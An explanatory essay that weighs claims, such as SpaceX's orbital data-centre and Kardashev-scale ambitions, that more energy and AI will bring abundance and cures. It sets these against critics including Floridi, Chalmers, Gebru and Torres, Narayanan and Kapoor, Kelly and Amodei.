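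There is some evidence that more computing makes AI systems more capable. In its share prospectus, SpaceX pointed to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which answer better when given more time to work on a problem. OpenAI's charts for the first of these models, o1, show diminishing gains, with accuracy on a mathematics exam rising by roughly the same amount each time computing increased tenfold. Each tenfold increase in power also adds the same amount to K. If the pattern continued indefinitely and all the extra power went into computing, an AI's abilities would rise in a straight line with K. That is about the most favourable case for treating K as a measure of intelligence, and even then each step up the scale would take ten times as much power as the one before.

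If both claims are true, they form a loop in which smarter machines capture more energy and the energy makes them smarter. This loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but each turn requires machines to build a lot of hardware as well as think.

### SpaceX's application and merger memo

Musk had connected AI with the scale before 2026. Space Explored (2025) quoted a post in which he calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per satellite, would add 100 gigawatts of AI a year. That total is correct if each satellite weighs a tonne. He thought this could eventually grow to more than 100 terawatts a year, which he called "non-trivial progress" towards a Type II civilisation.

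On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The company's immediate reason was the "explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026). The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system more ambitiously as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". In a footnote, the regulator cited Kardashev's 1964 paper and described the scale as a hypothetical method of measuring a civilisation's technological advancement.

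SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and bond requirement. Operators of such systems must normally launch half their satellites within six years and the rest within nine, and post a bond that they can lose if they fall behind. Via Satellite noted that the application gave no timetable for deployment, although the company claimed that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing "within a few years".

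Musk announced on 2 February that SpaceX had acquired xAI. Scientific American reported that the merger would value the combined company at $1.25 trillion. In his memo on the deal, quoted by IT-Online, Musk described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and repeated the application's sentence about Kardashev II almost word for word. He estimated that orbit would offer the cheapest AI computing within two to three years, according to The Space Review. Telecompetitor reported that he envisaged launches every hour and saw a path to launching a terawatt of new computing capacity from Earth each year.

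Musk argued in the memo for moving AI into space. He wrote that harnessing even a millionth of the Sun's energy would take over a million times as much energy as civilisation now uses, and that the only logical solution was to move the work to a place with vast power and room. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he added that little of the Earth's land is suitable for solar power, so anyone who wants to "ascend the Kardashev scale" has to leave the planet.

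He is right that nobody could capture a millionth of the Sun's output on Earth, because that is about 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet. But this doesn't show that AI needs to leave Earth now. Using International Energy Agency figures, Sachin Sharma calculated in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) that data centres took about 0.24 per cent of the world's primary energy in 2024. The agency expects their electricity use to more than double by 2030, to an average of about 110 gigawatts, which is still a small part of what the planet can supply. SpaceX has a better argument, which is that electricity grids are growing slowly. American electricity generation rose by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023, and a company that can't get a grid connection might reasonably look elsewhere. That is a reason to put some data centres in orbit, but not to capture the output of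 a star.

### Fifty-two doublings

The Sun emits 3.8×10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2×10¹³. A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8×10²⁰ watts, about 19 million times what humanity uses now, so the memo's "over a million times" considerably understates the ratio.

In the plan's first stage, SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts (10¹¹ watts) each year. That is about half a per cent of present human power use and 2.6×10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output, and it would raise K by 0.0002. The table shows how many times 100 gigawatts would have to double to reach various levels.

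| Level | Power | Compared with present human use | Doublings from 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of planned launches | 10¹¹ W | 0.5 per cent | 0 |
| Present human use | 2×10¹³ W | 1 | 8 |
| Type I on Sagan's index | 10¹⁶ W | 500 times | 17 |
| A millionth of the Sun | 3.8×10²⁰ W | 19 million times | 32 |
| A thousandth of the Sun | 3.8×10²³ W | 19 billion times | 42 |
| The whole Sun | 3.8×10²⁶ W | 19 trillion times | 52 |

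The goal is out of reach unless the launch rate grows. At a steady 100 gigawatts a year, capturing a millionth of the Sun's output would take nearly four billion years, even if no satellite ever wore out. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at 500 gigawatts, because every later launch would only replace an older satellite.

Steady doubling would reach the goal much sooner, which is why enthusiasts find it plausible. If capacity doubled every two years, the fifty-two doublings needed would take about a century. But each doubling requires as much new construction as all the earlier ones put together, and the last would mean building collectors for half of the Sun's output in two years. Musk's terawatt a year would cover a little over three of the fifty-two doublings, and his 100 terawatts a year would cover ten.

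The application's phrase "first step" is accurate only in a trivial sense, because the satellites would achieve a tiny part of what a Dyson swarm requires. They might still be a good investment, but their success or failure would reveal very little about whether anyone can build one.

### The prospectus and its warnings

SpaceX published a prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 20 May 2026 and amended it on 1 June. The amended version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists "Kardashev Type II" in its glossary, between inference and large language model. It defines the term as a civilisation that harnesses the full energy output of its star "to power unprecedented growth" and sustain its existence. Kardashev's own definition specified an amount of power but no purpose for it. Elsewhere in the document, the company foresees a spacefaring civilisation whose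 expansion would ultimately bring humanity to Type II, along with "unprecedented economic expansion" and an "age of abundance".

SpaceX also wrote that the Sun contains about 99.8 per cent of the solar system's energy. That is roughly its share of the solar system's mass, so the figure presumably counts all matter as energy. Solar panels can use only the light the Sun gives off, not its mass. A more useful figure in the prospectus is that a panel in orbit can generate over five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground, because it has near-constant sunlight and no atmosphere overhead.

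The prospectus shows more clearly than the memo how much work the plan involves. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would mean launching about a million tonnes annually, some 135 times the 7,400 or so tonnes that SpaceX had put into orbit in total by March 2026. The current version of Starship, the large reusable rocket on which the plan depends, should carry 100 tonnes, so launching a million tonnes would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. By the start of June, Starship had made twelve test flights, and the company expected it to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year.

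The chips are further off. SpaceX, Tesla and Intel are working on Terafab, which aims in the long term to make a terawatt of computing hardware each year. SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework for it and had not settled on specific projects, a timetable or spending.

SpaceX was more cautious still in the filing's section on risks. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that, according to an earlier version of the filing, the company's plans for orbital data centres and for settlements on the Moon and Mars relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reported in May that delays to Starship topped the list of risks. SpaceX warned that failing to develop the rocket on schedule, or to launch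 it often enough, would harm its ability to provide AI computing in orbit.

American law requires such warnings, and as Reuters pointed out, they also protect a company from later lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that the plan will fail. The dates give a stronger reason for doubt. By Musk's estimate of two to three years, orbit will be the cheapest place for AI computing by early 2029 at the latest. In the prospectus, SpaceX expects to begin deploying its AI satellites "as early as 2028" and to beat the cost of data centres on the ground "over time". Both can be right only if the satellites become the cheapest option almost as soon as the first ones fly.

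Outside experts doubt the timing more than the physics. Michigan Public (2026) quoted an expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thought a 100-megawatt data centre in orbit was feasible, but "certainly not in three years". SpaceX wants to add a thousand times that capacity each year. The satellites would also need to cool their chips by radiating heat into space, because there is no air or water in a vacuum to carry it away.

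The scale may also help to sell shares. Before the merger, the analyst Tim Farrar told Via Satellite that SpaceX's satellite internet business did little to support a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so investors had to look to more speculative opportunities. He called orbital data centres a "Rorschach test" for them. A goal of nineteen trillion times humanity's present power use is well suited to selling shares, because investors could never tell from a quarterly result that the company had missed it.

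### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Musk did not say how much intelligence a given amount of power would buy. Sharma's preprint of May 2026 offers a way to estimate it. He kept Kardashev's levels of power and asked how much machine computation each could support:

C = fPη

P is a civilisation's total power in watts, f is the fraction it uses for computing, and η (eta) is the number of operations a computer performs per joule of energy. Because a watt is one joule per second, multiplying the three gives C, the number of operations per second.

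Sharma set η at 10¹², roughly a tenth or less of what makers advertise for their best AI chips, to allow for cooling, moving data and idle time. To make the results easier to picture, he divided them by 10¹⁶ operations a second, a mid-range estimate for a human brain. If humanity used all its power for computing, it would get 2×10¹³ × 10¹² = 2×10²⁵ operations a second, equivalent to two billion brains. He rounded the population to ten billion to calculate each person's share.

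| Civilisation | All power on computing | 1 per cent of power on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Earth today | 2 billion brain-equivalents | 20 million, or one for every 500 people |
| Type I | 1 trillion | 10 billion, or one per person |

These numbers are very rough. Estimates of the brain's processing rate alone run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and nobody knows exactly what share of the world's data-centre computing goes to AI. Sharma put the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, so the true figures could be up to a hundred times higher or lower. He also stressed that a brain-equivalent is a unit of comparison and does not imply a mind. The equation leaves out software, though a better program can do more with the same number of operations.

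Sharma estimated that AI computing in 2024 amounted to between 2×10²¹ and 11×10²¹ operations a second, well under a thousandth of what the world's present energy could support. He concluded that allocation, rather than physical capacity, limits machine cognition today. Allocation here means how much power people choose to devote to computing and who gets to use the result.

Sharma is right that there is much room below the ceiling, but reaching it would leave no energy for food, heating or transport. Even then, two billion brain-equivalents would be only one for every four people alive. In his discussion, Sharma wrote that all of the Earth's present power would support more computation than 1 per cent of a Type I civilisation's power. By his own figures it would support less, 2×10²⁵ operations a second compared with 10²⁶.

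His conclusion about allocation depends on chips becoming more efficient, as he acknowledged. If efficiency rose tenfold by 2035, one brain-equivalent per person would still take half of the world's energy. With a hundredfold improvement it would take 5 per cent, and with a thousandfold about 0.5 per cent. If efficiency stalled, energy would be the limit after all, and that much computing would require an energy supply closer to Type I.

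The Kardashev scale is a poor guide to machine intelligence even if computation is all that matters, because it measures power and not efficiency. Power and efficiency count equally in Sharma's equation, so a chip that does 500 times as much per joule would have the same effect as moving from humanity's present position to Type I. Such an improvement may be possible. Sharma estimates that the brain is some 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as present AI hardware, and the theoretical limits on computing are far beyond the brain. A civilisation could therefore become much more intelligent without moving up the scale. Sharma thought that humanity's accessible future lay between its present position and Type I, and he called everything beyond that a thought experiment.

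### Mass and energy in place of money

Musk has also said that money will eventually lose its purpose and that mass and energy will take its place. This follows from his view of progress. If robots do all the work, a civilisation's output no longer depends on wages but on how much matter it can move and how much power it can collect.

Mass and energy would be awkward replacements for money. A kilogram of insulin is worth far more to a diabetic than a kilogram of gravel, and the energy needed to make each doesn't determine how much of either a country should produce. People use prices to compare such things, and even a very rich civilisation would have to choose between uses for the same kilowatt-hour. If everyone priced insulin and gravel in kilowatt-hours, they would have a new kind of money. That would not by itself help the poor, because a family with no claim on the satellites' output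 would be as short of kilowatt-hours as it now is of rupees.

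## Critics who call the hope a faith, an ideology or a misreading of technology

Many critics think promises like Musk's sound more like religion than engineering. Others call them an ideology that serves the people who make them. A third group thinks AI will matter a great deal but will take decades to spread through hospitals, farms and offices, much as electricity did.

### The rapture for nerds

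In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity. Its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, described most of the contributors as neither embracing nor rejecting "singularity dogma". In one of the essays, *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He compared it with the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of time and leave everyone else behind. Horgan understood why people longed for the singularity, but he considered it an escapist fantasy and thought scientists and engineers should be working on poverty, famine, climate change and AIDS.

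Horgan credited the phrase "the rapture for nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a character says it in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), so it need not be MacLeod's own view. The novel is set in the twenty-fourth century, after a near-catastrophic clash with former humans who uploaded themselves into computers and settled on Jupiter. Publishers Weekly called them "godlike, possibly insane". The kind of transformation that the phrase mocks therefore happens in the novel, and a reader could enjoy the joke and still expect a singularity.

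The hope resembles a religion in that believers expect an event, perhaps within their own lifetimes, after which hunger, disease and even death will end. Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison, and his principles ruled out a religious apocalypse. Kurzweil answered Horgan's charge by saying that he based his predictions on data, which show computing power growing exponentially over many decades. That is a fair reply about computers, but the data don't cover famine.

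Horgan also disputed, on factual grounds, the premise that engineers can manufacture intelligence. Kurzweil expected them to learn much of what they needed by studying the brain, but Horgan pointed out that neuroscientists did not know how brain cells encode information, which is still true. The developers of today's strongest systems instead trained large networks on text, so his objection applies to copying the brain but not to building AI in other ways.

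### Floridi's two churches

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made the religious charge most fully in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). He attributed three dogmas to the "Church of Singularitarians": that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive today must either prevent it or ensure it is benign. Mostly people who fear superintelligence hold these dogmas. Floridi says little about cures or abundance in the essay, though some of his arguments also apply to those hopes.

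Floridi complained that believers rely on statements too weak to support them. Some say that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared. He agreed, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Others say only that a superintelligence could appear, which just means that the idea doesn't contradict itself. He answered those who rely on Moore's law with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and weighs over 30 now, so if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years. Growth that looks exponential often slows and then stops.

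He was less convincing when he called singularitarianism irrefutable, because its dated predictions can be checked, even if believers can always choose new dates. Good expected his machine within the twentieth century and Yudkowsky once set 2010 as a target, and both were wrong.

Floridi thought that true AI was "utterly implausible" because nobody knew how to begin engineering it. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in imitating human conversation, before 16 July 2018. No program did. In 2025, however, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

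Floridi would not regard that as intelligence. He also criticised the "Church of AItheists", who say that computers only shuffle symbols, so there is nothing to discuss. In his view, digital machines already "outperform us in ever more tasks, despite being no cleverer than a toaster", and that alone is changing how people live. This supports the hopeful argument more than he intended, because a medicine can work even if the machine that designed it does not understand chemistry. If machines without real intelligence can outperform chemists, they could still bring most of the benefits people hope for, although "superintelligence" would be the wrong word for them.

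After Floridi repeated his case in the *Financial Times*, The Next Web (2016) called him "flagrantly disconnected" from the real world, which insulted him without answering his argument. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compared his writing with Bostrom's and treated both as narratives with their own assumptions and values. If that is right, Floridi's account of ordinary machines and foolish people needs as much examination as the story of the singularity.

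The remaining complaint, made by both Floridi and Horgan, is that the hope is a distraction. Floridi called singularitarianism a rich-world preoccupation that makes people forget famine, poverty and appalling living conditions. But people who believe superintelligence would end famine see building it as a way of working on famine. The complaint is justified only if the hope is false, or at least so unlikely that the same effort would save more people elsewhere.

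### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers regretted that academics had largely ignored the singularity, and suspected that its highly speculative flavour was to blame. He spoke about it at a conference of singularitarians in 2009. A post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he refused to define "AI" or the two more advanced kinds, "AI+" and "AI++", that his argument mentioned. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied definitions and set out premises, so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny. In plain words, his argument is this:

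1. Within centuries, people will build AI, a machine at least as intelligent as the average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than anyone alive.
3. Within further decades there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which surpasses the cleverest person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse.

Each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest.

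Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it too. He based the second on the observation that people can improve almost any program they have written. The third rests on his "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thought opponents would do best to attack this thesis, which is also the weak point of Good's argument. If each generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth would be over a hundred times as intelligent as people. If the gains shrank from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, no machine would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than people.

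None of these premises of the hopeful argument is about the motives of the people who believe them, so the comparison with religion is not an objection to any of them. A believer may long for immortality and still be right about machines, just as someone who badly wants rain may be right that it will rain. The comparison does give a reason for care, because people who want something badly tend to judge the evidence for it too generously.

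Chalmers's argument also leads only to superintelligence, not to the benefits hoped for from it. He named a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among its dangers. He distinguished abilities that machines can use to increase those same abilities, such as programming, from the abilities people care about for their own sake. The abilities people care about will grow explosively only if they depend closely enough on the self-improving ones, which he found more plausible for science than for happiness. Hunger falls somewhere between the two, since ending it takes both scientific work, such as breeding hardier wheat, and political work, such as getting an army to let grain through.

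The paper did interest academics. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on it.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the research institute DAIR after Google forced her out in 2020. Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they now criticise. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* appeared in April 2024 in the journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and the consolidation of power. It asks why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most intellectual work. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym:

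- **T**ranshumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds;
- **E**xtropianism, the optimistic creed of the circle in which the word "singularitarian" arose;
- **S**ingularitarianism;
- **C**osmism, in its modern form a hope of spreading through space and merging with technology;
- **R**ationalism, here meaning the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning;
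- **E**ffective **A**ltruism, a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible;
- **L**ongtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres's central claim is that the values behind the race to AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the AGI movement, that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and that talk of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, mentions the promise of utopia alongside the seven trillion dollars that Altman reportedly wanted to raise for it.

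The historical claim is partly right. The best evidence for it is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. A digest of the paper on the website Globaïa dates his development of transhumanism to his presidency, yet quotes his best-known statement of the idea from 1957. The error matters little, because Huxley had been active in the society since the 1930s. Gebru and Torres also cite a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. An outsider has good reason to ask who would decide what counts as an improved human being.

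But the link with eugenics is much stronger for transhumanism than for the other six TESCREAL ideologies. Good and Vinge based their argument for a singularity on what machines might do, and singularitarians are connected with Huxley mainly through the Extropians. In *TESCREAL*, a later summary, Torres dates the whole movement to the early 1990s, which fits the Extropians but not the effective altruists. Giving What We Can, one of the first effective altruist organisations, started in 2009 and asked its members to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty in poor countries.

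Bad origins don't make an idea false. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but medical researchers still use his statistical methods to test whether drugs work.

Apart from the history, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot test a system meant to do everything as they would test one with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays. They can test the X-ray system because they know what it should do and where it will be used. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers do not agree on what AGI is. Developers test general systems for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but they can test only for dangers they have thought of. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks instead. This is a serious alternative for medicine, because if enough tools for defined tasks, such as AlphaFold, could produce the cures,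 nobody would need a superintelligence to get them.

### Becker's technological salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, extended the criticism to technology billionaires in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He described an "ideology of technological salvation" that appeals to its believers because it turns every problem into a technical one, makes them money, and promises escape from all limits, including death. He recommended that governments tax away all personal wealth above $500 million.

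Becker first disputes the premise that poverty, hunger and disease persist because too little intelligence has been available to solve them. If people are poor because others hold the land, the money and the votes, a smarter machine will not necessarily help them, and it may help its owners more. His second point concerns the condition that whoever controls the machines will use them for everyone's benefit, which Gebru and Torres also challenge when they write about power. AI companies ask for money, land and electricity now in return for benefits later, but no law requires them to deliver those benefits.

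### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepted part of the case, agreeing that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything except elections and free speech, but a medieval peasant would mainly notice how much the two parties have in common.

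According to Brennan, Torres is wrong to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths of sick children. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. An ideology that includes both men cannot explain what either wants to do about AI. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AI hold none of these views, according to Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. But that makes it harder to explain the race by the ideology.

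Torres has also called TESCREALism a secular religion in which people create heaven for themselves. Brennan answered that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so.

Brennan thought the real disagreement was about facts, since people who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change. Brennan also asked what Torres, who had once called for slowing or completely halting innovation, would put in place of technological progress. The strongest point in the reply is that only about half of all children lived to the age of 15 for most of history, and now 96 per cent do. But this supports medicine and economic growth in general, and someone can accept it and still doubt that a handful of companies should build a superintelligence.

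Brennan's reply, which predates Becker's book, answers only half of Becker's argument. It shows that AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers want different things, but not that the owners of the machines would share what the machines produce.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They called AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can control and expect it to change the economy over decades. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal, so the word did not mean unimportant.

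They based this on a distinction between stages that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they called innovation, turns a method into a product that someone can rely on. In diffusion, the product spreads through a society as people learn to use it and change their organisations, habits and laws to suit it. A record test score is evidence only of invention, and each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

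Their favourite precedent is the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but for decades factory owners got little benefit from electricity. Many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains came around forty years later, once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

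In medicine, they pointed to a program from the hospital software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when researchers at the University of Michigan tried it on their hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its successes were cases doctors already knew about. A more intelligent program might avoid this mistake, but a hospital would have to test it on patients to find out.

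This criticism mainly attacks the step from having the technology to ending the problem. Oral rehydration salts, a mixture of sugar and salt that costs pennies, have saved millions of children with diarrhoea since the 1970s, yet fewer than half of the children who need them get them. No further invention is necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a superintelligence would have the power its believers expect, because they think people with good tools can come close to the best possible performance at some important tasks, such as predicting elections. (That experiments rather than thought set the pace in medicine is a related claim.)

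Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI was already spreading faster than the theory allows, because people don't wait for their institutions to adopt it. Doctors, for example, were asking chatbots about patients on their own initiative. A chatbot also needs no new wiring, and a machine as capable as a person might fit into an office much as a new employee does, without anyone rearranging the building.

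### What has happened since

Invention has moved very fast, as the leap in FrontierMath scores shows. Narayanan and Kapoor had not predicted that AI would soon stop improving, and anyone who took "normal" to mean that was wrong.

Adoption has been slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) uses Census Bureau figures that show the share of American firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, they will do so in less than three. Either would be much faster than the spread of electric motors, which took until about 1920 to supply half the power in American factories. But the figure counts any use of AI, including by firms that use a chatbot to tidy emails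 and have not reorganised their work.

The benefits of AI are further behind. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a similar gap in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor, although chatbots are less than four years old and factories took four decades to make good use of electricity.

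AI companies are the main exception to slow diffusion. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A company that develops AI has strong reasons to use it and needs nobody's permission. Slow diffusion elsewhere would therefore do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside such a company, though it would slow the delivery of whatever the explosion produced.

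Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but this now looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The result weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because a donation is only a small sacrifice and many donors are glad to have made it.

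The two computer scientists later clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), repeating that normal technologies can still be disruptive and hard to predict. Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon be too easy to be useful. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a "strong" AGI, roughly a machine that could take over any human job, and that such a machine would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

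That agreement narrows the dispute considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor think a strong AGI is unlikely in the near future, so they too are questioning whether engineers can manufacture enough intelligence, at least on Amodei and Altman's timetable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about that, the history of the electric motor becomes a much weaker guide. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use the motors, but a strong AGI could help to work out its own uses, though hospitals and governments would still have to allow them.

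## Whether more intelligence would bring faster cures

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thought the delay would begin in the laboratory, long before hospitals had a cure to adopt. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he argued that cures depend on experiments, and that experiments take time however clever the person or machine that designs them.

### Kelly's objection

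Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He agreed with the singularitarians that a machine smarter than people was possible and might well arrive before 2045, but he expected very little to happen the next day. The machine could not discover how cells age just by reading every scientific paper and thinking hard. Somebody would have to run experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Likewise, he wrote, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

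Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later receives the parts of a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Something like the first step has since happened, though no such machine followed. In 2020 AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but it had learned from some 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century.

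He was too dismissive of reading, though. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described similar blood problems in people with Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Nobody had connected the two, and Swanson reasoned that fish oil might help people with the disease. Doctors still had to test the idea, and a small trial later found that fish oil helped some of these patients.

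The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in an essay for Project Syndicate that people who assume cancer is curable in principle can easily assume that a cure is close. He imagined showing today's cancer treatments to scientists from 1971, the year the United States launched its "war on cancer". The treatments would look like science fiction to them, but they would be dismayed that there was still no cure. This is a good warning against optimism, but fifty years of human research can't show what millions of artificial researchers would achieve.

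Kelly had "no doubt" that a superintelligent machine would speed up science. He denied only that the results would be instant, and he did not estimate how large the speedup would be.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei also rejects the idea that greater intelligence would transform the world instantly. He borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one resource helps little when another is scarce, as when an air force has pilots but no planes. He lists five things that would limit progress even if intelligence were plentiful: the speed of the outside world, data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to be severe at first, but thinks AI could gradually be used to get around most of them.

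Kelly argues that the speed of the outside world limits research. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, and a scientist often needs the result of one experiment before she can design the next. Amodei replies that researchers could run many experiments at once and might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. He also hopes for a reliable measure of ageing, so that trials of anti-ageing drugs would not have to last decades. Regulators already accept some substitute measures of this kind. For example, they approve HIV drugs based on how much virus remains in the blood.

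But substitutes can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Researchers reported in 1989 that two of these drugs had more than doubled the death rate in a randomised trial. Doctors could have thought about heartbeats for much longer without discovering this. But once researchers have shown that a substitute works for a type of drug, they can use it in many later trials, so using substitutes would save more time as the years went on.

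A shortage of data can limit what even a superintelligence could discover. Physicists have many theories and too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner. In biology, he thought poor data were more often the problem than scarce data. When he worked on measuring proteins, he often could not tell from the results which type of cell a protein had come from. Because of such problems, many biologists concluded that AI could analyse their data but never improve them. Amodei replied that he meant a "virtual biologist" that would choose the experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new instruments. That is a good answer to the biologists' objection, but the experiments would still take time.

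Complexity limits what intelligence can achieve, because small errors grow exponentially in some systems. Suppose errors in a forecast double every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A superintelligence would be little better than a doctor if all illness worked like this, but medicine seldom needs such forecasts. Vaccines prevent measles even though nobody can predict which cell the virus would enter first. The problem is probably worse in cancer, because tumours mutate during treatment.

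Constraints from humans include laws, ethics and habits. Amodei thought trials involved unnecessary bureaucracy and suggested that AI might help improve the system or set up places with lighter rules. Some such changes are possible without putting anyone in great danger. Researchers testing malaria vaccines sometimes infect volunteers on purpose, under close supervision, and get an answer in weeks. They could not do the same with a fatal disease that has no treatment. An AI that respected these limits would have to persuade people to change the rules, which requires different skills from chemistry.

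The laws of physics are the only limit that Amodei considered absolute, and they matter least here because curing Alzheimer's disease would not require breaking them.

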